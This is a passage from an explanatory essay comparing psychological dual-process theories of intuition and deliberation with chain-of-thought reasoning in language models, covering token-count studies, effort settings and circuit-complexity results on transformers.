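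If certain answers required deliberation, people would rarely give them when prevented from deliberating. De Neys cites a meta-analysis in which limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised prosocial choices by only 3.1 percent on average. In one of the largest studies of reasoning problems, similar restrictions lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation helped, but people still gave about five-sixths as many correct answers without it, or at least with much less of it.

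### Answering twice

Averages like these can't show whether people who end up with the right answer began with a wrong one, so experimenters ask each person to answer twice. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, participants briefly saw four dots in a three-by-three grid and had to remember the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer a problem about probabilities. After picking out the pattern from four grids, they answered the same problem again, with no deadline and no pattern to remember. Remembering the dots occupied their working memory and the deadline left them little time to think, so their first answers should have been intuitive.

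Let *a* be the number of people who are right both times, and *b* the number who start wrong and finish right. Among those who finish right, the share who were right from the start is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Under exclusivity, this share should be close to zero.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four experiments with this design and found that people often gave correct first answers, quickly and confidently, even though the problems also suggested a tempting wrong answer. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem and again questioned the idea that good reasoners reach the right answer by correcting themselves. Reviewing these experiments and later ones, De Neys concludes that people who finish with the right answer typically started with it. He reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas and for choices about sharing money. Some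 people correct themselves, as Frederick's crossed-out 10s show, but De Neys thinks they are the exception.

Even people who give the tempting answer often seem to sense that something is wrong. In an easier version of the marble game, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has more red marbles and better odds. People who choose the large tray in the original game tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do in the easier version. In several studies this also happened under time pressure or memory load, although a few others found no such effect. De Neys infers that the correct answer also occurs to these people intuitively, but less strongly than the tempting one.

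*The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, reports that cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.44 with getting the right answer at the first attempt and 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. Squaring these correlations shows that ability accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in correct intuitions and 5 percent of the variation in corrections. So clever people seem to do better mainly because their intuitions are better. De Neys suspects that practice explains the better intuitions. Schools teach fractions for years, and comparing two ratios may become as automatic as reading. He admits that there is little direct evidence for this so far.

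Deliberation may help people find reasons for their answers. Bago and De Neys found that people who were right at the first attempt often struggled to justify their answer, whereas those who were right after deliberating could usually justify theirs. People may therefore use some of their deliberation to find arguments for what they already think, an idea that Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have developed into a general theory of reasoning.

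Deliberation also corrects fewer mistakes than the popular account suggests. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 correct answers on an eight-item version of Frederick's test. When the experimenters told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average rose to 3.9, which means they corrected about 23 percent of their mistakes. Most of their errors therefore can't have come just from failing to notice that an intuition was wrong.

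A defender of exclusivity could object that three seconds leaves time for a little deliberation. De Neys replies that the original evidence for exclusivity came from the same methods, and that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads typically don't change the results. But he concedes that no experiment can completely rule out deliberation, so exclusivity always remains possible. He also argues against exclusivity on theoretical grounds: if intuition had no access to the deliberate answer, people could not reliably tell when they needed to deliberate.

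### Where De Neys may be wrong

More than 60 researchers responded to De Neys in 34 commentaries. Stanovich and Toplak denied that any recent theory of reasoning relied strongly on exclusivity. They pointed out that psychologists had known since the 1970s that practice can make deliberate operations automatic. De Neys replied that Stanovich, in influential work from 2000, had expected more able people to do better because correct answers needed deliberation. Stanovich doesn't defend exclusivity now, whoever is right about the history.

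A more damaging objection is that people can get the right answer quickly for the wrong reason. In *Illusory Intuitions*, Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023) describe how they first reported evidence that people intuitively recognise valid arguments, then found that people were responding to a superficial match between the wording of the premises and the conclusion. Invalid arguments with the same kind of match produced an equally strong effect. When the match and logic favoured different answers, quick answers mostly followed the match and slow ones mostly followed logic.

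De Neys had already said that intuition and deliberation might reach the same answer by different methods. He expects some overlap, because he thinks it unlikely that people would pick up a misleading shortcut in so many different areas. But the results of Handley and colleagues limit what the two-answer experiments can establish. A person may say "5 cents" immediately because they remember the puzzle, which wouldn't help them solve a new one. The experiments are evidence against the idea that only deliberation can produce certain answers, but they don't show whether certain kinds of reasoning require deliberation.

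Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, separates producing an answer from choosing it. Intuition might suggest both 5 cents and 10 cents, and a person might still need deliberation to choose 5. The experiments show that deliberation isn't always necessary, since many people choose the right answer under pressure. But Dewey thinks researchers should keep the weaker claim that some answers are more likely to result from deliberation. Otherwise they couldn't decide which answers to compare when looking for differences between intuition and deliberation, for example in brain scans.

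The best evidence for exclusivity comes from research on mindreading, psychologists' term for working out what other people believe. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, describe experiments in which participants have to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Three-year-olds tend to look towards the place where the person will mistakenly search, but when asked where the person will search, they name the wrong place. Their gaze seems to reflect a quick process that is separate from the slower one that produces their answers.

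The quick process also fails to track some mistaken beliefs. When a person was mistaken about where an object was, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked in the right direction. When the person was mistaken about which object it was, all three groups looked in the wrong direction, although their spoken answers improved with age as usual. Low and colleagues conclude that people can work out this second kind of mistake only by thinking slowly.

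De Neys replied that quick mindreading often succeeds. That is true when the other person is mistaken about location, but it doesn't explain why adults, after a lifetime of practice, still look the wrong way when the mistake is about identity. He also said that he had never ruled out exclusivity in every area, and it may hold for mindreading. It also holds for unfamiliar problems. Frankish, a philosopher who thinks that intuitive processes generate deliberation, noted that people sometimes have no intuitive answer, and De Neys agreed that they can then get one only by deliberating. For most people 17 × 24 is such a problem. The experiments therefore refute exclusivity mainly for problems whose principles people have practised, such as comparing simple fractions.

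*Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* (Feiman, 2023) rejects the kind of task that both sides use. Nearly all these experiments add a tempting wrong answer, which Feiman compares to studying how people walk by tying weights to their ankles. The results show how well people cope with interference, but not how they reason without it.

Feiman's main example is Jean Piaget's research on children. Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins and then spread one row out. Children as old as six said the rows no longer had the same number, and Piaget concluded that they did not understand number apart from length. Later psychologists removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood far more than he had thought. Similarly, almost everyone sees that Jane is more likely to be a teacher than to be a teacher who walks to work, and Feiman wants to know how. His criticism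 applies equally to De Neys, who bases his account of how intuitions develop on tasks with tempting wrong answers. It would also apply to anyone who judged a language model's reasoning only by its answers to trick questions.

### A thin theory and a thick one

In the version of the theory that most people know, the two systems differ in many ways at once, including speed, effort, awareness and accuracy. Few specialists now defend defining the systems by all these differences together, although that definition keeps appearing in the opening paragraphs of their papers, as Melnikoff and Bargh showed.

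Evans and Stanovich defend a much thinner theory, which defines Type 2 processing only by working memory and cognitive decoupling (supposing something without believing it). Somebody who picks the small tray of marbles within two seconds, by habit, has used Type 1 processing and got the right answer. Somebody who spends five minutes building a careful case for the large tray has used Type 2 processing and got the wrong one. Both examples are consistent with the thin theory but awkward for the thick one.

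Research on skill supports a similar distinction. Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan (2023) separate control processes, which operate in short-term memory, from learned responses in long-term memory. People looking for a target on a screen begin by checking the objects one by one, so they take longer when there are more objects. After enough consistent practice, the target attracts their attention automatically. A stroke in the right parietal cortex can severely damage controlled processing and leave automatic processing intact. This evidence would be stronger if paired with an injury that damaged automatic processing and left controlled processing intact. Shiffrin and colleagues also admit that the boundary between the two is imprecise.

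The thin theory also has a difficulty, because its two defining features may not always occur together. Evans emphasises working memory, while Stanovich emphasises decoupling. They regard their definitions as compatible because people with a large working memory also tend to score well on the intelligence tests that Stanovich associates with decoupling. But a correlation between people doesn't show that every process that uses working memory involves a supposition. Participants who memorise four dots in a grid use working memory but don't seem to be supposing anything. The spontaneous but effortful processes that Melnikoff and Bargh mention would also be a problem if the effort falls on working memory, because they would have one defining feature of each type.

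Writers on AI mostly borrow from the thick theory. Li and colleagues take from it the idea that slow reasoning removes bias, and Roitman uses little besides speed. Basing the analogy on the thin theory would mean setting aside speed and accuracy and asking whether a language model's written text serves as a working memory, and whether the model can use that text to explore a supposition without treating it as true.

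## Does a longer chain of thought mean more effort, and what decides its length?

Researchers can test the effort claim without first settling what System 2 is. They need to give people and a model the same problems, time the people, and count the model's tokens.

### Seconds and tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues made this comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. They gave people and reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek's R1, the same problems from seven tasks. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted a model's tokens instead of timing it because its speed depends more on the hardware than on how much work it does. A given model needs roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure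 of that work.

The table draws on *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), which both reused problems from the study.

| Task | What a problem asks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Add or subtract | 84 |
| Arithmetic in words | Add or subtract | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 32 |
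| Consistency judgments | Are these statements consistent? | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, such as A > B and B > C | 84 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Make a physical or social inference from a very short story | 144 |
| Visual puzzles | Work out how one coloured grid becomes another, then apply the rule to a new grid | 400 |

Within each of seven tasks, de Varda and colleagues checked whether the problems that took people longer also drew longer chains of thought. The correlation averaged 0.57, which is substantial for two such different measurements. In a task with that correlation, chain length accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's times.

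They also compared whole tasks and found a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic took the least thinking for both people and models, and the visual puzzles took the most. This correlation is more striking, but it rests on only seven points, one for each task. If the tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 0.80 to just under 1. Hu and Wang left out the visual puzzles, used two other models and got about 0.89. With six points, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.99.

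The tasks weren't a random sample, either. Two of the seven are arithmetic, and the visual puzzles are very different from sums. People need time to take in the grids and more time to draw their answer. In the records that Wang analysed, the slowest quarter of failed human attempts at these puzzles had a median of 79 edits to the grid. A model needs many tokens just to write a grid out. When tasks differ this much, almost any measure that grows with the size of a problem would probably put them in a similar order, whether or not it reflects effort.

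The correlations within tasks are therefore better evidence, though they vary widely. On the visual puzzles, Wang found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought, had a correlation of −0.05 on the same puzzles, so not every model that produces text shows the link.

### Three letters to the journal

Three critical letters followed, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In March 2026, in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with downloadable weights, on six of the tasks. They varied the length of its chain of thought from none to the longest setting, and accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They also looked at 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People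 took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both kinds.

Vankov and colleagues argued that if token counts reflected human-like reasoning, more tokens should have improved the model's answers and fewer should have harmed them, but this doesn't quite follow. The effort claim is about which problems get long chains, and a model could produce longer chains on the problems people find hard even if it could solve them without those chains. Wang had to drop arithmetic from the reanalysis because every reasoning model got nearly everything right, and when problems are that easy for a model, removing its chain can leave its accuracy unchanged.

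The result makes "effort" a doubtful name for what the tokens measure. Working out 17 × 24 counts as effort because people who stop halfway don't get the answer. But on most of these tasks, gpt-oss-120b could answer about as well without the tokens.

Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models learned a pattern from their training data. If harder problems came with longer worked solutions, a model could reproduce that pattern without responding to difficulty itself. Hu and Wang cite evidence against this as a full explanation from earlier work on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The larger models, which had learned by reinforcement, had a mean correlation of 0.64 with human times, compared with 0.34 for the smaller models. If copying long solutions were enough to produce the correlation, the smaller models should have kept most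 of it. Still, 0.34 is well above zero, so copying may account for some of the correlation.

Hu's letter, as Hu and Wang summarise it, raised a different worry, that a chain of thought may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce the right next tokens without describing the computation that produces them. *Beyond Semantics* gives some support for this. It found that models trained on corrupted chains, whose steps were unrelated to the problem, solved about as many problems as models trained on correct ones.

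De Varda and colleagues answered that a chain doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict how long people take. De Varda had already told MIT News that the chains often contain mistakes or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language. These claims are consistent because every token requires another run of the network, whatever the token is. The study therefore supports only the claim that a longer chain means more effort, and it isn't evidence that the chain shows the model's reasons.

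Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, using the example of a bird and a car. Both take longer to make a longer journey, for instance, but a car doesn't have wings. De Varda and colleagues accepted this, but said that their finding was a regularity worth explaining and that it concerned what problems require of a sensible solver, not the steps by which people or models meet those requirements. Adding five numbers takes more steps than adding two, whether on paper, on an abacus or in the head. Any reasonably efficient step-by-step solver should therefore show some correlation with human times. That makes the effort claim more credible but less interesting, since the correlation can't show that the model resembles System 2 in particular.

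### An effort setting that changed little

Many reasoning models let users adjust how much they reason. Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort to see whether more reasoning would affect the match with human times. The correlation across tasks barely changed. It was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the average chain was about as long at high effort as at low. Length changed more on the consistency and relational problems, but still by little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had said that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the chains. They nevertheless interpret the result as showing that the setting is only an upper limit, and that training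 has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. That may well be true, but the experiment can't establish it, and their statistical tests of whether the setting mattered were inconclusive too.

Other models respond much more to the effort setting. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, which studied models making a series of choices, estimates that GPT-5's reasoning costs nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. These ratios are large partly because GPT-5 reasons so little at minimal effort. It used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step at low effort, and a thirtieth of that is 7 to 17 tokens, which is hardly a chain of thought. But going from low to medium still more than tripled the cost. Effort levels evidently aren't equivalent across models, so a study of one family can't show what the setting does in another.

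Hu and Wang's comparisons within arithmetic are more useful. Each compares two conditions that differ in difficulty, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The harder condition produced the longer chain in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that made little difference, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent comparisons would be.

The best of these comparisons is between sums that require a carry, such as 18 + 34, and sums that don't, such as 12 + 34. Both have the same number of digits, so the length of the problem can't explain the result. People took reliably longer over sums with a carry when they saw the numbers as digits, but not when they saw them as words. The same pattern appeared in the number of tokens gpt-oss-120b wrote, but the smaller model didn't show it clearly. The finding suggests how to reconcile Hu and Wang with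 Vankov and colleagues on two-digit sums. The model may write slightly more for these sums, but by too little to notice in 12 problems.

Among Hu and Wang's six tasks, the "intuitive" one took people the longest and drew the longest chains from the models. "Intuitive" here refers to the subject matter, everyday knowledge of objects and people, and not to System 1, which should have made the task the quickest. People also had to read a story before making the inference, and reading a paragraph takes longer than reading "12 + 34" but isn't necessarily harder work. Response times can't distinguish longer reading from greater effort, though a measure such as pupil dilation, which Kahneman used, might. The study links response times to token counts across tasks, so a conclusion about effort would require the further assumption that longer times reflect more effort.

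### Close calls

The content moderation experiment in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) avoids part of this problem because its items all look alike. In it, 1,854 American adults each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post more likely to break a platform's rules. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then judged the same pairs. The posts varied at random in who wrote them, what they were about, and whether they contained swearing or a slur.

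When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, against a median of 11.2 seconds for all pairs. The models also wrote more, by about 60 percent of the median token count for Gemini, 100 percent for o3 and 280 percent for Grok. Davidson assigned the slurs at random, so the difference in slurs between the posts must have caused the changes in both time and tokens. This partly meets the request from Vankov and colleagues, because Davidson manipulated the difficulty of the task, though not the chain of thought.

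Davidson reads the result as a switch from quick heuristics to slow deliberation, in line with dual-process theory. If only one post contains a slur, that is enough to decide between them, but when both or neither do, people and models have to consider other features. Gemini's chains fit this description, typically moving from the observation that both posts break the rules to other features, such as whether one attacks a particular person.

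But a single process would produce the same result. In the threshold model that Hayes and colleagues defend, a decision takes longer when the options are nearly equal. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the effort claim but not for two kinds of processing. Davidson also suggests sending cases with unusually long chains to a human moderator. For that purpose, it doesn't matter what the number of tokens measures as long as it rises with difficulty, which it may not always do. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research in which models used more tokens on easier problems.

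### Persisting and giving up

Even when there is a correlation across problems, people and models can differ greatly in how they deal with a single problem. Wang reanalyzed the data from the cost-of-thinking study, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, and people who failed often seem to have given up early. The reasoning models' failed attempts, however, had chains about 26 percent longer than their successful ones.

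Compared with successful chains of the same length, the failed chains also contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" on the visual puzzles and repeated more phrases on the relational problems.

Wang's data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so this result compares different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model. The intuitive problems gave similar results, but on the relational problems, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. The models made only five to eight mistakes each on the relational problems, so their results provide very little evidence.

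Wang explains the difference with a standard idea from decision theory. More thinking is worthwhile as long as it is likely to improve the answer by more than it costs. Let *V*(*s*) be the value of stopping in state *s* with the best answer found so far, and *κ* the cost of one more unit of thought. The value of thinking for one more unit is then

E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ) | *s*ₜ] − *κ*

where E is the expected value given what the thinker knows at time *t*. Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 points and each minute of thought costs half a point. If another minute would raise the chance of being right from 50 to 60 percent, it brings one point on average and is worth spending. If the minute after that would add only two percentage points, it brings 0.2 points, and it is time to stop.

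People follow this rule at least roughly. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured thinking times in over 12 million online games. Players spent longer on positions where more computation was more useful, and stronger players did this more. A position can be very hard to play without being worth more thought. If every move loses, for example, there is no point in looking for the best one.

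A reasoning model may lack the *κ* term. If its training rewards only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward after 20,000 tokens as after 200, so the model isn't trained to stop working on problems it can't solve. Developers can add *κ* to the reward as a penalty for length, but they choose its size. Wang also mentions that training may reward features of long answers for their own sake. Either the missing penalty or this extra reward would explain why a model might find the same puzzles hard as people do but continue where a person would stop.

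### How people could know when to deliberate

The formula assumes that a thinker can estimate what more thought would bring. De Neys argues that the usual dual-process theory makes this impossible in just the cases where it matters. Deliberation takes effort, so people need a way to start it only when their intuition is likely to be wrong. Suppose that intuition supplies "10 cents" for the bat-and-ball problem, and that only deliberation can supply "5 cents". Before deliberating, the person has only one answer, so nothing conflicts with it. To detect a conflict, they would need the second answer, which they can get only by deliberating.

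The parallel model avoids the difficulty only by having people deliberate about everything, so De Neys drops exclusivity instead. In his model, intuition can suggest both 5 cents and 10 cents, with different strengths. The closer the strengths are, the more uncertain the person is. Deliberation starts when uncertainty passes a threshold and stops when one answer becomes strong enough to bring uncertainty back below that threshold.

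A toy version makes this clearer. Give each answer a strength between 0 and 1, and let uncertainty be

*U* = 1 − |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

with a threshold of 0.5. Someone for whom 10 cents has a strength of 0.9 and 5 cents a strength of 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.3, and writes down 10 cents. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, uncertainty is 0.9 and the person starts to work it out. Someone with a lot of practice might have 0.1 and 0.9, an uncertainty of 0.2, and the right answer straight away. A problem like 17 × 24, which suggests no answer at all, gives two strengths of zero and the maximum uncertainty, so it also leads to deliberation.

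De Neys's argument rules out a switch that works by comparing the intuitive answer with one that only deliberation can produce, but it leaves room for switches that rely on rougher signals. An unfamiliar problem, or a first answer that was hard to come up with, could prompt a person to deliberate even if they have no rival answer in mind. The feeling of rightness that Ball and Richardson describe could be another such signal. Switches of this kind would often get it wrong. People who answer 10 cents, for example, usually feel fine about it. The evidence that people who choose the tempting answer are slower and less confident fits De Neys's model well, but such signals could also explain it.

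### Settings, routers, monitors and stopping points

A similar decision has to be made for AI systems, because longer reasoning takes time and costs money. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge the same for a reasoning token as for a token of the visible answer. All three also let customers influence how many reasoning tokens the model uses. As of September 2026, OpenAI had its effort setting, Google had a token budget for Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic was replacing the token budget on its newest Claude models with an adaptive effort setting.

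An effort setting has little in common with human effort except the name. The user chooses it, often before typing the question, and it contains no information about whether that question needs thought. With an adaptive setting, the user indicates roughly how much effort to use, and the model decides how much to write for each question.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, a separate component that read each message and passed it either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on users' behaviour, such as when they switched models by hand.

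The router chooses before any answer exists, so although this looks like a switch between System 1 and System 2, it matches neither the default-interventionist model nor the parallel one. De Neys's problem therefore applies in full, since the router has no answers to compare and must rely on surface features of the request. A question in which a bat and a ball cost 1.30 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball looks like a trivial sum. A router might learn that such sums are often traps, but only if its training included enough of them.

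IBM's SOFAI follows the default-interventionist model much more closely. A fast solver produces an answer with a confidence score. A separate monitor then checks that score, the solver's record on similar problems, and the time and resources available. It calls the slow solver if the fast answer looks doubtful and a better one would justify the extra effort. This rule is close to the formula for the value of thinking and explicitly accounts for the resources used. IBM's researchers took the design from psychology, so its resemblance to human thinking isn't independent evidence that machines and minds arrived at the same solution. The monitor also has the weakness De Neys's argument implies. If the fast solver is confidently wrong on a new type of problem, the monitor can't detect the error from the solver's confidence or record.

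The remaining arrangement involves no separate part. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by producing an end marker, a token it chooses in the same way as any other. At every step, the end marker has some probability *h*. If *h* stayed at 0.005, the chain would average 1/0.005 = 200 tokens, and if it stayed at 0.0005, the chain would average 2,000. In practice, *h* changes with the text so far. It might be tiny in the middle of an equation and rise sharply after a line that confirms the answer. Training adjusts these probabilities along with all the others, so a model can learn when to stop without anyone writing a rule for it.

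This is the least like the popular picture of two systems, since one network does everything, but it may be the closest to De Neys's model. Before a chain begins, the network already gives some probability to several possible answers. For the altered bat-and-ball problem, these would probably include both 15 and 30 cents, and their probabilities could correspond to the competing strengths in De Neys's model. We might then expect a longer chain when the two probabilities are close. Consistent with this, Davidson's models wrote more when the posts were equally offensive. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the same effort setting, cost about three times as much to run when a choice came with a default option. The extra reasoning may have gone into weighing the default against the alternatives.

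Neither finding shows that competition between answers controls the length of the chain, because a model could instead have learned to give longer replies to certain kinds of question. A direct test would be to have the model answer the altered puzzle immediately, record the probabilities it gives to 15 and 30, and check whether its chains grow longer as different prices bring the two probabilities closer together.

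## Two kinds of processing, or one process repeated?

A language model uses the same parameters to produce a quick one-token answer and every token of a long chain of thought. This counts against the claim that the two involve different kinds of processing, but doesn't refute it. One network could contain a mechanism that guesses answers and another that works them out, just as one computer processor can run both a spelling checker and a calculator. Before looking for a second mechanism, though, it makes sense to ask how much the first could achieve by repetition alone.

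### Five cups

Within a forward pass, a layer can use what lower layers have worked out for the current token and all earlier ones, but it can't send its own result back down for more processing. A network with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most 60 layers' worth of steps that depend on one another, however long the question is. Once the model writes a token, though, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, so writing 100 tokens makes the longest possible sequence of dependent steps about 100 times as long.

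Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and somebody keeps swapping two of them.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 2nd | B A C D E |
| 2nd and 5th | B E C D A |
| 1st and 3rd | C E B D A |
| 4th and 5th | C E B A D |

Anyone who writes down the order after each swap needs only the latest order and the next swap to work out the next order, so a thousand swaps take a thousand easy steps. A model can do the same by writing the orders in its chain of thought.

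Without notes, the model has to get from the list of swaps to the final order in one pass. If it followed them one at a time, it would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps. A shortcut is to combine the swaps in pairs. Together, the first two move the 1st cup to 5th place, the 2nd to 1st and the 5th to 2nd. The network can work out every pair at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Four swaps take two rounds, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take 20. If each round took three layers, 60 layers would be enough for a million swaps. A single pass does have a limit, but a deep network that learned the shortcut in training might not reach it on questions of ordinary length.

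### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have proved versions of this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by comparing them with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, wired together. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same as the input grows. The number of gates can increase, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

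*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ (an earlier result) |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can solve with about log *n* of memory |
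| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The upper limits apply to transformers in general. The results about what a chain makes possible require extra assumptions: each attention operation must divide its weight equally among the tokens it selects, no token may attend to itself, and the network must use a slightly generalised form of normalisation (a step that rescales its numbers). In all the results, the precision of the network's numbers can grow slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help with, and they point out that the longest chains in the table would take too much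 computation to be practical.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result, for transformers that calculate with fixed-precision numbers, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With *T* written tokens, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. In their proof, each token is the output of one gate, and the network produces it by looking up the two earlier values that the gate needs and combining them. This requires a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the numbers that mark each token's position, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's network works for every length. Neither theorem shows that ordinary training would produce such a network.

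Li and colleagues also explain why very short chains add little. If a chain has 20 tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are about a million possible chains. A circuit can check them all at once and pick the consistent one, which takes more gates but hardly any more depth.

### Are the assumptions still conjectures?

Tracking five cups is in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like log *n*. No problem in NC¹ is harder than the cups, so if TC⁰ included the cups, it would include all of NC¹. The proof that a transformer can't track the cups without notes, when its precision grows with the text, therefore assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Theorists widely believe this, but it is still a conjecture. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls the kind of lower bound that would settle it a central open problem.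 According to *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (October 2026), nobody knows whether even some weaker circuits, which have fixed depth and gates that count remainders but no majority gates, can compute a majority vote.

Recent AI work on neighbouring problems doesn't settle the conjecture either. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a Claude model's computer-checked proof that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the matrix's size. That result is about algebraic formulas, not circuits with logical gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* covers an OpenAI preprint about multiplying matrices. According to an analysis by the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, the preprint's argument also implies that circuits need more than a constant multiple of *n* gates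 to check a list for duplicates. But a shallow circuit can do that check by comparing all the pairs at once, so this bound wouldn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

Li and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a transformer's numbers have fixed precision and it rounds after every operation, it can solve only problems in AC⁰ without a chain. AC⁰ is like TC⁰ without majority gates. Mathematicians proved long ago that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long list contains an odd number of 1s. These circuits can't track the cups either, because the final order reveals whether the number of swaps was odd. Real models store their numbers in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so this theorem may be closer to practice. But it applies only to sufficiently long lists, and it doesn't give a length at which a real model would start to fail.

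### Does this make two kinds?

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems like the cups, in which each step rearranged five items. Without written steps, the models were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five possibilities. With written steps, even networks with very few layers did well. The steps helped partly because the models could read them back, and not only because they gave the models more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training other models to produce the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models did better than those trained only on final answers, but on the serial problems they did much worse than models that could read their earlier steps.

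Adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7 was easier. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a network can add the numbers in parallel, and models did well on lists of moderate length without writing out intermediate steps.

All this is good evidence that a chain of thought lets a model do things it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of processing. In Li and colleagues' proof, the network does the same operation at every step. The theorems do separate chains that grow like log *n* from chains that grow like *n*, but these are rates of growth. They don't give a number of tokens at which the processing of a particular list of 40 swaps changes from one kind to another. Even in a quick reply such as "The ball costs 5 cents", the model is already reading back its own text by the time it writes the number.

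Riedmiller's master's thesis, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (2025), argues for the opposite conclusion. It classes neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2, and holds that intelligence requires both. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is a problem for any strong version of that view, since a transformer with a long enough chain can do whatever a symbolic program can do in polynomial time. Riedmiller could still be right that a symbolic program does it more reliably or with fewer resources, and the thesis does weigh resource use against accuracy. But it also relies on language models' systematic failures at formal reasoning, and that evidence looks dated after Claude's proof about the permanent. Defenders of the thesis could reply that Lean, a symbolic program, checked every step of that proof.

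### Deliberation built out of intuitions

Some people already think human deliberation is one process repeated. The philosopher Frankish, who thinks intuition generates deliberation, calls System 2 a virtual system. On this view, people deliberate by manipulating symbols they learned from their culture, such as words, numerals and diagrams, either on paper or in imagination. Each manipulation breaks the problem into parts small enough to solve by intuition. In long division, for example, the written layout breaks the problem into a series of easy sums. A person intuitively solves each one, writes down the result and recognises what to do next.

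Frankish thinks this explains why deliberation uses so much working memory, since holding words and images in mind takes effort. It would also explain why people can often report how they deliberated, because they can remember the words and images they used.

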